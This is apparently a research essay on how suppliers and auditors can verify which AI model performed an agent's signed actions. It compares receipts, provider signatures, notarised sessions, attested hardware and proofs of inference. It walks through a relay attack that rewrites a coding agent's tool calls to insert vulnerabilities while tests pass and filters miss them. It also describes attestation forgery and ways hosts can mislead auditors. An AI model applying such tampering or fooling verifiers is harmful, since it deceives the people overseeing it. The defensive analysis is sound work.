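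Two of its tests found problems even with an honest host. Five receipts with valid signatures contradicted the log entries they referred to, and the verifier accepted them until the software compared the fields. The Codex version joined the parts of a command with spaces before hashing it, so an instruction to delete one file named "old report" would look the same as an instruction to delete two files, "old" and "report". The signature on such a receipt would be valid, but the auditor couldn't tell which command the agent had requested.

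### Who is bound when an agent signs

Existing contract law supports a good deal of the accountability view. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two companies' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. A party may prove who was behind an electronic record in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure works, so a signature is evidence but not conclusive proof. In the EU, a company can use a qualified electronic seal, a signature that meets strict technical rules. Courts then presume that the data are intact and that their stated origin is correct, but this presumption doesn't cover how the company produced the text.

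A small Canadian case shows that the model may matter little in deciding who is liable. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal found it liable without any information from the airline about what kind of chatbot this was.

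The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its authority. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when a delegated agent acts outside its mandate. Suppose the clerk had told the agent to approve nothing above 1,000 dollars, and it approved 4,800. With a human employee, many courts would ask whether the company had made the employee appear to have the authority. A certificate that the company obtained for its agent would presumably count against the company, but this is an argument by analogy.

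If a US consumer gives someone their debit card details, federal rules treat that person's transfers as authorised until the consumer tells the bank they are no longer authorised. The rules refer to a "person", and it isn't obvious how they apply to a software agent that buys the wrong thing. Card networks also divide losses by contract. When a cardholder passes their bank's identity check during an online purchase, the loss from fraud usually moves from the merchant to the bank. An agent's signature is evidence only that software with a certain key sent the order, and it would move the loss only if the network's rules gave it that effect. Signed payment mandates, which record what a user has authorised, could supply some of the missing evidence.

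### Where accountability runs out

A supplier with a claim against the company can recover only what the company can pay, and only if the supplier can find it. Someone could register an identifier for 88 cents, sign valid orders for a month and disappear. Defenders of the accountability view can reply that traders have always dealt with strangers and handle the risk with deposits, credit limits, insurance and payment in advance. Suppliers can also insist on certificates from an issuer that checks company registers. Proof that M ran wouldn't help a supplier collect money from a bankrupt company either. This is a good reply for large orders, but a service that handles transactions of a few cents each with thousands of unknown agents can't investigate them all.

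Accountability also depends on someone noticing the harm. The supplier will notice if its 4,800 dollars don't arrive. But suppose the company replaces M with a cheaper model that wrongly rejects 3% of valid invoices, compared with 1% for M. Each affected supplier sees one rejection, which M might have made too, so nobody has a clear reason to complain. Defenders answer that the signature makes lying riskier, because each approval that says "model: M" is now a signed false statement. A contract can set a penalty for such statements and let the auditor inspect the company's bills from the provider. This could work well, but only if the auditor checks those bills as well as the signatures.

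Even when the harm is obvious, the company may deny fault. It could blame a thief who stole the key, or a provider that changed the model without telling it. The accountability view has a strong answer to this, at least between businesses that have a contract. The contract can make the company liable for everything signed with its key until it reports the key stolen, whatever went wrong on its side. The supplier then doesn't have to prove fault, and the company can make its own claim against the provider.

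People outside the contract don't get that protection, and they often have to prove that the company was careless. New EU product liability rules will help some of them. The rules include software and apply to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. The injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless, and courts can order a company to disclose evidence. Compensation covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a business's lost income.

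The evidence in such a case may consist mostly of the host's own records. In one of Linfeng Zhou's tests, an outsider kept a checkpoint of the first 400 entries in a log of 600. With it, the outsider could detect that the log had been cut to 350 entries, but not that it had been cut to 550. A host that expected a lawsuit could therefore delete its newest records undetected, unless someone outside the company had kept a later checkpoint or a receipt for one of the deleted records.

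## The case for having the provider or the receiving service sign

The company that signs the approval also has the most to gain from a false one. It saves money if a cheaper model does the work, and in a dispute it will want records that favour it. Some designers would therefore have someone else sign. The provider can confirm what it returned to the host, and the service that receives the agent's action can confirm what arrived.

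The ten-line script can't produce a provider's signature, because the provider keeps its signing key on its own machines. If the supplier insists on that signature, somebody has to send the provider a request and get an answer. What the supplier then learns about the model depends on what the provider signs and whether the provider is honest.

### An attack between the provider and the host

Many hosts connect to the provider through a relay, a service that forwards requests to different providers, because it is cheaper or avoids regional restrictions. *Rewriting the Response Path* is about agents that work this way. Of 25 popular applications for which a custom connection makes sense, 23 accept one, although this doesn't show how many users choose it. A relay has to decrypt each message to know where to send it, so it can also change the message. The paper cites a survey of 428 relays on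 public markets, nine of which inserted code into answers.

Their attack on a coding agent works like this:

1. The agent asks a model to fix a bug, and the model returns a tool call with a correct edit.
2. The relay changes one part of the edit to introduce a security hole.
3. The relay sends the altered draft back to the same model, using the customer's account, and asks it to smooth the surrounding text. The wording looks like the model's own because it is.
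4. The agent applies the edit, runs the tests and reports success.

In a trial with Anthropic's Claude Code, the relay replaced a function that neutralises untrusted text with one that marks the text as safe. The edit opened a website to malicious scripts, but every unit test passed.

The researchers also ran the attack on bug fixes for Django, a web framework, with five models. The code failed a hidden security check in 69.0% of the altered runs, compared with 10.5% of honest ones. They say the public tests still passed in these cases, but those tests passed in only 51.7% of all altered runs, so at most about half of the altered runs can have passed the tests and failed the security check. The result was clearer on APPS, a set of programming exercises, where 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the flaw. The best filter for suspicious content caught only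 30% of the altered APPS solutions, presumably because the relay had inserted ordinary-looking code.

### How the signing gateway stops it

The proposed defence, called sign-c, pairs a signing gateway at the provider with a checking program beside the agent. The gateway signs the value

*b* = (*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))),

where *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn number, *q* is the request and *c* is the part of the answer that the agent will act on. The function κ puts *q* and *c* into a standard form, as A2A does with agent cards, because honest relays often reorder fields or change the spacing. For an answer, the standard form contains the identifier, name and arguments of each tool call, plus the reason the model stopped. In the invoice example this covers the amount and the invoice number. It doesn't cover ordinary prose, so a relay could still change an explanation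 that the clerk reads.

A relay could remove the signature, and the agent might then accept the unsigned answer. To prevent this, the checking program has a list, fixed at installation, of which routes must carry signatures and which keys to expect. The relay can still block the answer, but the user will notice.

In tests, sign-c blocked all 353 altered APPS solutions and all 58 altered Django edits, and it rejected none of 694 honest answers from another benchmark. Sign-c added about 3 milliseconds to calls that typically took almost 18 seconds. The tests used the researchers' own gateway on a popular open-source relay, not one run by a model provider. The honest traffic included reordered fields and changed spacing, but not streamed answers that a relay had reassembled or answers it had translated from one provider's format to another's. Either could cause false rejections in practice.

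Nothing in *b* identifies the model that answered. The checking program links the answer to a model through the key it expects on a given route, so it catches a relay that diverts the request to a model behind a different key. The researchers exclude dishonest providers from their analysis. If the provider put a cheaper model behind the same gateway, the signatures would still verify.

The design also protects the host, not the supplier. To convince the supplier, the company would have to forward the provider's signature along with its own approval. Even then, the company could have dictated M's answer in the prompt. The supplier would spot this only if it saw the whole request, which may include instructions the company wants to keep private. Every scheme in which the provider signs has this problem, because the provider can vouch that M produced the answer but can't vouch for the prompt.

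### What EigenAI's signature covers

EigenAI, a service that runs language models for developers, already signs its answers. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, an undated documentation page from the company behind it, gives the signed text as

chain identifier + model identifier + prompt + output,

with nothing between the parts. The chain identifier distinguishes the main blockchain network from a test network. To check an answer, the recipient rebuilds this text, works out the signer's address from the signature and compares it with the address that EigenLabs publishes.

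According to the page, a valid signature proves that EigenLabs' service generated the response, that nobody has modified it since, and that "the specific model, prompt, and output are authentic." The mathematics supports only part of this. It shows that someone with EigenLabs' key signed this text. The model identifier is whatever appears in the "model" field of the response, and EigenLabs' own software fills in that field. If the software ran a smaller model and wrote "gpt-oss-120b-f16" anyway, every step of the check would succeed. The recipient has EigenLabs' word for the model, although the word is now signed. (EigenAI also aims to make its inference repeatable, which would let others test that word.)

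The missing separators also let the company pass off part of its prompt as the model's output. Suppose the company sends the prompt "Check invoice 17. Approve 4,800 dollars." and the model answers " Done." The company could then show the supplier the prompt "Check invoice 17." and the output " Approve 4,800 dollars. Done." Both versions join into the same text, so the same signature verifies for both. The standard Ethereum prefix adds the total length before signing, but that length is also the same for both. Including the length of each part in the signed text would fix this.

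The signed text has no timestamp or nonce, so a host can reuse an old answer whenever the same prompt comes up. A supplier could ask the company to put a fresh nonce in the prompt. The signed text also includes only the "content" fields of the messages. EigenAI's examples follow a common format that puts tool calls in a separate field, so the signature doesn't seem to cover a tool call that approves an invoice.

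### Two draft designs for signed answers

Two proposals from 2026 would make such signatures more precise. Both are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and neither is a standard.

*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) borrows from email authentication, in which a sender's domain signs outgoing mail. The provider signs its name, the model's name, the time, a hash of the request, a random identifier chosen by the client and the exact bytes of the answer. Each field has its own line, and the signed text includes the length of the answer, so nobody can move words from the request to the answer. A public register lists each provider's keys and models and shows whether the provider promises to sign everything.

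Suppose a customer asks a relay for model X and the relay sends the request to the cheaper model Y. The relay can't forge a signature for X. If it sends no signature and X's provider has promised to sign everything, the customer's software rejects the answer. If it passes on the genuine signature for Y, the customer can see that it names Y. Provider signatures can therefore expose a switch made by the relay, but not one made by the provider itself.

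Flores states that "a seal is not evidence that the named model actually performed the computation." It does give the customer lasting evidence of who made a false claim. However, a provider can report its key as compromised, which invalidates every signature ever made with it, and an outsider can't tell whether the key was really stolen. Customers should therefore keep a copy of the register from the day they received the answer.

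*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) adds a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The draft, due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless renewed, uses a chain of signed records to link each answer to the deployed model, its weights and its training data. A hash identifies a model more precisely than a name because it changes whenever the weights do. If the weights are public, outsiders can compute the hash and compare it with the recorded one.

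But the provider's software supplies the hash just as it supplies the name, so it could sign M's hash while running something else. Sharif lists silent substitution by the provider among the threats, and the signed hash alone wouldn't stop it. The deployment record does also have a field for a hardware attestation, a different kind of evidence.

### What large providers sign today

Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed each answer in a way that tied it to a model version and training data. Some large providers attach signatures to a model's reasoning, but for a narrower purpose. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the blocks of reasoning that Claude returns have a signature field. When a developer sends a block back in a later request, Anthropic's servers use the field to verify that Claude generated it. Developers are supposed to treat the field as opaque,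 so a supplier couldn't check it independently. Google's Gemini models return "thought signatures", encrypted records of the model's reasoning that help it continue in the next turn.

Neither is a public statement about which model wrote the final answer. Computing time is unlikely to be what keeps providers from signing, since sign-c added only 3 milliseconds. Providers may see little benefit in giving customers lasting evidence that could be used against the provider.

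### Recording a web session with a notary

A host can get evidence of a provider's answers without the provider's help. An ordinary record of their encrypted connection won't do, because both ends use the same secret keys and the host could have written it. Web Proofs get around this by giving part of the host's secret to a third party, the notary. Grigor and colleagues build their system on TLSNotary, an existing tool for this. For the invoice, it would work as follows:

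1. The host and the notary open a connection to the provider together. Neither can complete it alone.
2. The host sends a request that names M and receives the answer. The notary helps with the encryption but doesn't see the text or learn which server it is.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the record of the session, which fixes the contents.
4. The host gives the supplier the record with the API key hidden. The supplier checks the notary's signature, the server's identity and whether the request fits the template in the agent's identity document.

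The ten-line script fails this test because it has no session to show. The template also limits how far the host can dictate an answer, but only if the supplier can see enough of the request to check it.

The supplier now has to trust the notary. If the notary and the host cooperate, they can fake a session, so a notary run by the company would prove nothing to the supplier. Grigor and colleagues suggest using an independent organisation, splitting the role among several parties, or running the notary on protected hardware. In their tests, protected hardware added about 12% to the total time.

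They describe the overhead of Web Proofs as typically under three times a direct call. Their measurements show that it depends on the model and grows during a conversation:

| Model | Direct call | First message with a notary | 32nd message with a notary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 seconds | 1.16 times as long | 1.93 times as long |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 seconds | 1.51 times | 3.35 times |
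| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 seconds | 1.37 times | 3.67 times |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 seconds | 1.77 times | 6.70 times |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 seconds | 1.77 times | 7.89 times |

By the 32nd message, four of the five models exceeded the headline figure. The time grows because each request resends the whole conversation, so the notary has more data to handle. Over a full session with Claude Haiku 4.5, the overhead averaged about 2.4 times, assuming direct calls would have stayed at 1.8 seconds. An invoice that needs two calls should be near the lower end. However, the test requests were only 500 bytes long, and the public notary accepted at most 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session. A long set of instructions with an invoice attached could exceed that limit.

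Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that attaches a proof to each trade. It fetches market data through a relay on protected hardware, which is faster than a notary and good enough for public data. It then gets a decision from Claude Haiku 4.5 in a notarised session. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model call also went through the relay. That delay hardly matters for an agent that trades periodically.

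With these proofs, an investor can check that Anthropic's server returned the decision and the owner didn't write it, but not that Claude Haiku 4.5 ran, because the framework assumes that the provider does what it promises. The design also doesn't prevent replay, so a host could present an old proof as new.

How reasonable that assumption is depends on who has a motive to cheat. The owner of a trading agent could profit from falsifying a single decision, whereas Anthropic probably has no interest in that trade. A provider could still save money by sending many customers' requests to a cheaper model, even if it doesn't care how they use the answers. A notary would accurately record the cheaper model's answers. Whether providers substitute models in this way is an empirical question.

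### Receipts from the service that receives the action

In Basu's design, the host's own runtime writes the receipts. *Notarized Agents* moves that job to the services that the agent calls, in a protocol named Sello. Suppose the company hires an outside firm to host its agent, and the supplier runs an online billing service that accepts approvals:

1. The agent gets a signed authorisation token that contains the company's public encryption key. It presents the token when it sends the approval.
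2. The billing service verifies the token and processes the approval.
3. The service writes a receipt with an identifier derived from the token, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the company can read it, signs it with the service's own key and sends it to a public log. Independent witnesses co-sign the log, which makes later changes detectable.
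5. The company searches the log for its token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

The host can't forge or remove the receipts, so if it reports one approval and the log contains receipts for two, the company knows something is wrong. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the time to send it to the log.

These receipts mainly help the company, which wants to know what its agent did. But the service that signs them may have interests of its own. A supplier could sign a receipt for a $48,000 approval that it never received. The signature of the company's agent on genuine approvals guards against this, because the supplier can't forge it. It makes sense to use both signatures, since the supplier's receipt also stops the host from hiding an approval.

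The receipt has no required field for the model. The billing service receives a token and an approval, so the ten-line script would also get a valid receipt. The model provider could issue receipts too, since the agent calls it like any other service, and it could add the model's name as an extra field. That receipt would be equivalent to a provider-signed answer, and there would again be only the provider's word that the name is correct.

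Sello handles stolen keys better than the AIRP design in one respect. A receipt's validity depends on when it entered the log, not on the time the signer wrote on it. A thief therefore can't make a forged receipt valid by backdating it, and the service can't disown its old receipts merely by revoking the key. Flores leaves a public log of the register's history to future work.

The log doesn't guarantee a complete record. Its operator could return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would pass every check. The company could guard against this by downloading the whole log or using several logs. But an agent leaves no trace when it acts through services that don't issue receipts, and *Notarized Agents* puts current adoption at zero. A billing service has little reason to do extra work to help its customers audit their own agents unless those customers or a regulator demand it.

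The table lists the ways in which each party could still mislead someone who relies on these mechanisms.

| Mechanism | The host | The model provider | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing gateway (sign-c) | Dictates the answer in the prompt, or shows only the best of several answers | Runs another model | A relay changes the unsigned prose |
| EigenAI's signature | Does the same, reuses old answers, or presents part of the prompt as output | Runs another model | A relay replays an old answer to a repeated prompt |
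| AIRP seal | Dictates or selects answers | Runs another model, or disowns old seals by reporting a stolen key | The register's publisher marks an honest provider as revoked |
| Signature with a weight hash | Dictates or selects answers | Runs another model and signs the declared model's hash | A thief with the provider's root key forges the whole chain |
| Web Proof | Selects answers or reuses old proofs | Runs another model | The notary helps the host invent a session |
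| Receiver-signed receipt | Runs any program, or acts through services that don't sign | Runs another model | The receiving service signs a false receipt, or the log's operator withholds a true one |

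## The case for tying the signing key to attested hardware

A provider that signs its answers can still run a different model from the one it names, because its own software fills in the name. With attested hardware, the processor records which software the machine loaded, and the signing key exists only inside that machine. If someone swaps the named model for a cheaper one, the record should change, and the recipient can reject the message.

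Engineers call this kind of hardware a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a computer that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator is supposed to be able to read or alter. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) explains that a TEE separates the party that runs the chip, such as a cloud company, from the party that secures it, such as Intel. This separation appeals to the supplier because the chip maker has no financial stake in the invoice.

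### How the key gets tied to the software

The current server designs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a complete computer that runs as software on a larger one. They encrypt its memory with keys that the host never receives. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, use such a machine to issue signed credentials. Their design ties the signing key to the software like this:

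1. As the protected machine starts, the hardware hashes the software that it loads. This hash is the *measurement*, μ.
2. The software inside generates a key pair. The private key stays in the encrypted memory.
3. The software asks for an attestation report and supplies a hash of its new public key. The hardware signs that hash together with the measurement, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.
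4. From then on, the software signs messages with its own private key and attaches the report.

If *pk* is the new public key and *n* is a nonce that shows the report is fresh, the report and its signature are

report = (μ, *H*(*pk*), *n*) and σ = Sign(chip's private key, *H*(report)).

The recipient then makes four checks:

1. Follow the certificates from the chip's key to the manufacturer's root key, and verify σ.
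2. Compare μ with the measurement of a published build.
3. Hash the public key that came with the message, and compare the result with *H*(*pk*) in the report.
4. Verify the signature on the message.

Until the first three checks succeed, *pk* could belong to anyone. The recipient doesn't have to contact the protected machine for any of this.

Recipients sometimes have to trust the cloud provider as well as the chip maker. For example, Breckenridge and colleagues ran their prototype on Google's cloud, which provides Intel's measurements in a token signed by Google instead of providing Intel's own report.

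### The approval from a protected machine

Suppose the company moves its agent into a protected machine and publishes the source code, so that anyone can build the program and compute μ. The program sends each invoice to M and signs the approval that comes back. The ten-line script would have a different measurement, so the supplier's software would reject its approvals at the second check. The company can't give the script the real key either, because the key never leaves the protected machine.

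This works only if the published program signs nothing else. If it included a function that signs any text the host submits, the script could call it and every check would pass.

If M runs on the provider's computers, the company's report shows only that the published program sent the provider a request for M, not that M answered it. To prove that it did, the provider would need its own protected machine, and the company's program could check the provider's report before accepting an answer. The supplier would then know that published code wrote the prompt, M answered it, and the same code signed the result. Unlike a provider's signature alone, this arrangement would stop the company from dictating M's answer in the prompt.

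The host still chooses which invoice to submit. If the signed approval includes a hash of the invoice, the supplier can check that hash against the invoice it sent. The host could also run M on the same invoice twenty times and keep the one approval. The program could refuse to process an invoice twice, but the host controls the disk and the power switch, so it could restart the program from an earlier copy of its saved state. Preventing that would take a counter that the host can't reset.

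### What the measurement has to cover

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a design for running clusters of protected machines. Before the operating system starts, the hardware computes a measurement that covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, its initial files and the programs that run on top. A language model's weights are often too large to include at that stage, so the software loads them from a disk later. They must therefore be measured separately, along with anything else that affects the answer.

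| Part | What the host could do if nobody measured it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Load a smaller or altered model |
| Inference code, which runs the model | Return prepared text, or forward the request to another model |
| Settings | Reduce the model's numerical precision, add a fine-tuned component or change the standing instructions |
| Graphics processor (GPU) and its firmware | Do the calculation on an unprotected GPU and alter the result |

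*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for individual answers. Its software hashes the inputs to an operation, which can include the model and the question, runs the operation, and hashes the output. It puts these hashes into the attestation report, with a separate attestation from the GPU. For the invoice, the report would link M, the input *x* and the output *y*, which is close to the definition of computational fidelity. The system also covers fine-tuning and evaluation, so a provider could attest that a model with a certain hash achieved a certain test score.

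The GPU needs its own attestation because it does most of the calculation and sits outside the main processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's H100, reports that each GPU leaves the factory with a unique, permanent identity key. A security processor on the chip signs reports with a key derived from the chip's built-in identities. But the GPU's protection requires a protected virtual machine on the main processor, and anyone who breaks into that machine undermines the GPU's protection too. The recipient therefore needs reports from both chips and evidence that they are in the same computer.

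A signature on the weight file can't replace these reports. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Each signature covers a list of hashes, one for each of the model's files, including the weights and configuration. Someone who downloads a model can check that it came from NVIDIA and that nobody has altered it. But NVIDIA made the signature before the invoice existed, and the signature stays valid even if the host leaves the file on a disk and runs something else.

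The signed file is still useful as a reference. Measured software could verify NVIDIA's signature while loading the weights and stop if the check fails. The attestation report would then show that a program with this rule was running.

### What the protection costs

Protected hardware would be a hard sell if it made models much slower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs, a model from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. They ran the same workloads with the protection on and off:

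| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU, with unpatched software in a poor configuration | About 35 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The protection hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Most of the delay comes from encrypting commands and data as they travel between chips. Each command to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, the protected machine took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. When the researchers bundled the commands in advance, the ratio fell to 1.04. A host that runs the standard software unchanged may therefore see a much larger slowdown than the headline figures.

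Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which develops confidential-computing software, so an independent replication would be useful. They didn't measure how long it takes to start a protected machine or produce a report, or test whether the protection holds.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations on Intel TDX and an H100. They say they aimed for low overhead relative to ordinary confidential computing, so this figure seems to exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself. Even with that included, the total would be far below the overhead of a long web session with a notary.

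### Attacks on the attestation keys

An attestation report is itself a signature, so it is trustworthy only if the chip's key stays secret. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a certificate from a trusted computer can be forged only with negligible probability under standard cryptographic assumptions. One of those assumptions is that the attacker doesn't have the key. Researchers have shown several times that someone who can open the server may be able to get the key, or obtain a false report without it.

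The four attacks in the table all use an *interposer*, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, and the cost of Battering RAM comes from eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. SGX is an Intel design that protects individual programs. Current servers use DDR5 memory, and DDR4 is the previous generation.

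| Attack | Hardware | What the researchers obtained | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | An attestation key, within 45 minutes | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Secrets from protected memory, and the ability to tamper with it | Under $50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys; on AMD, signing keys from a program in a protected machine | Under $1,000 |
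| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On Intel TDX, valid reports with a false measurement | $159 in parts |

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted Intel keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign an attestation report for any software on any computer, even if it had no protection running. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000.

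They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads without protection, by presenting a GPU report from a different computer. A host could do the same to run a cheaper model while showing a report for M. The AMD result matters for agents too, because an agent's signing key is also a secret inside a protected machine, and a thief who can extract it doesn't need the chip's key.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged a report without stealing any key. On their own Intel TDX machine, they replaced the stored measurement with that of a trusted build, and the hardware then signed the false value. In the invoice example, this attack could give the ten-line script the published program's measurement, and all four of the supplier's checks would succeed. The $159 covers parts, not research or assembly labour, but the team has published its board designs and firmware.

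The chip makers don't dispute these results. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations. Both companies responded to DDRop the same way, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

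A software update is unlikely to solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says no update can change how existing processors encrypt their memory. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

### For which hosts the makers' reply holds

The makers' reply is reasonable if the people who would gain from a false report can't physically access the machine. A company that rents a server from a large cloud provider normally can't open it, and the provider has little interest in a 4,800-dollar invoice. Breckenridge and colleagues assume this kind of setting.

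Asad and colleagues point out that the assumption is a little odd. In a cloud, the same firm usually owns the building and runs the software that manages the virtual machines. Their design relies on the firm not to tamper with the hardware, but not to run the software honestly. This makes some sense, because an employee can misuse remote access from a desk but has to visit the server room to install an interposer. The visit can be brief, though, and De Meulemeester and colleagues note that an attacker can get access through technicians and contractors, tampering during delivery, or legal orders.

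The reply fails when a company runs its agent on its own servers, because the supplier wants protection from that company, which can open the machine whenever it likes.

The case for attested hardware also fails for networks that pay strangers to run machines. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which each virtual machine must prove its state again roughly every 72 minutes. This gives little protection against an operator with a stolen attestation key, who can forge a new report each time. The network also ties each virtual machine to the internet address it first used, but an address doesn't show who can physically open the server.

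The supplier can't rely on the company's word that it rents from a cloud. The basic check accepts any genuine chip of the right type, so the company could forge a report with a key from a server on its own premises. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that people often confuse proof of what software is running with proof of who has custody of the machine.

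Sakurai's proposal adds proof of custody. A data centre's operator signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the recipient compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from another processor doesn't help an attacker, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD can issue special signing keys to cloud providers.

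The supplier must then trust the data centre's owner as well as the chip maker. The supplier would gain nothing if the company issued these certificates for its own servers.

The makers can't give the same reply to attacks that need no physical access. In April 2026, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestation reports using only software (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). Another group had disclosed StackWarp that January, which let a host run its own code inside an AMD-protected machine (The Hacker News, *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*, 2026). AMD issued updates for both flaws.

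Breckenridge and colleagues require recipients to reject reports from machines below a minimum platform version, which should exclude machines without such updates. This check may not be enough for AMD's older Milan processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret seed from which a Milan chip derives its report-signing keys. Someone with this seed could presumably sign a report that falsely lists the latest version. A cautious recipient might refuse all reports from these processors.

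### Code that the recipient cannot inspect

The supplier's second check compares μ with a published build. If M is a closed model, the provider won't publish the weights and may not publish the software that runs them. The supplier then has only a hash and the provider's claim that it stands for M. The supplier can't tell whether the program always runs M, sends easy invoices to a cheaper model, or signs any text that comes with a secret password.

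The auditor could still use the hash to check whether the software has changed. If the auditor spent a month testing a build with measurement μ, and today's approval comes with the same μ, then the software is the same, whatever the provider calls it. This holds only if the measurement covers everything that affects the answers. A program that downloads its settings from elsewhere without measuring them could change its behaviour while μ stays the same. Even a tiny correction produces a new hash, so after a genuine update the auditor must repeat the tests or trust the provider that nothing important has changed.

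Someone else can inspect the code instead. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, a trusted authority gives the recipient the expected hashes, so the recipient never has to see the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) has a similar purpose, and warns that the strength of the evidence depends partly on whether the list of expected values is up to date.

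Breckenridge and colleagues suggest having a language model do the inspection. The model would run in a protected machine, read the secret code and issue a signed finding. In their example, a bill-payment service wants to assure a merchant that it deletes card numbers but doesn't want to reveal its code. The merchant would learn that a particular model, given a particular prompt, concluded that one version of the code deletes the card numbers. The merchant would also need evidence that the service runs that version.

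The model could be wrong, and the code's owner could write the code to mislead it. In a related test, Breckenridge and colleagues had a model judge people's expertise from their real Amazon purchases, and extra purchases on a modest budget noticeably shifted the score.

Publishing M's weights and inference code would solve only part of the problem, because most of NVIDIA's GPU protection is closed. Gu and colleagues had to intercept communications between its parts and read patents to work out what each part does. An NVIDIA talk and the company's patents name different processors on the chip as the one that performs attestation. Gu and colleagues say this discrepancy doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But a supplier that inspected every line of the published code would still have to rely on NVIDIA for the firmware underneath it.

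## The case for proving the computation mathematically

A *proof of inference* is a file that shows mathematically that a fixed set of weights turns a given input into a given output. Anyone can check it later on an ordinary computer, without having the weights or knowing whose machine did the work. With attested hardware, the supplier must rely on a chip maker's firmware and on whoever can open the server, but a proof of inference depends on neither.

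The ten-line script can't produce the proof. The proof is built from the intermediate results of M's calculation, so whoever makes it has to run that calculation on this invoice.

The main drawback has always been the cost of making the proof, although that cost has fallen a long way since 2024.

### Turning a model into equations

The *prover* makes the proof and the *verifier* checks it. In the invoice example, the prover is the provider and the verifier is the supplier or the auditor. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a complete system for models of about 30 billion parameters. It works roughly like this:

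1. Before any invoice arrives, someone publishes a *commitment* to the weights. Like a hash, it is a short value that fixes them, so different weights would need a different commitment.
2. The prover runs the model on the input and records the intermediate numbers.
3. It commits to those numbers too.
4. It proves that they follow from the input and the weights by the model's rules.

For the last step, the rules have to be equations between whole numbers. Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime *p*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. Someone could use this to cheat, because different numbers can have the same remainder. If *p* were 101, 4,800 and 53 would count as equal, because 4,800 = 47 × 101 + 53. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and the system proves limits on the numbers in each equation so that a false result can't pass as true this way.

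### Checking a matrix product at a random point

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose the prover claims that *AB* = *C*, where

- *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4),
- *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8),
- *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The verifier could multiply *A* by *B* itself, but for a real model this would mean redoing the work. Instead, it picks two random numbers, say *r* = 3 and *s* = 2, and blends each matrix into fewer numbers:

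1. Blend the rows of *A* as (1 − *r*) × first row + *r* × second row. This gives −2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (7, 8).
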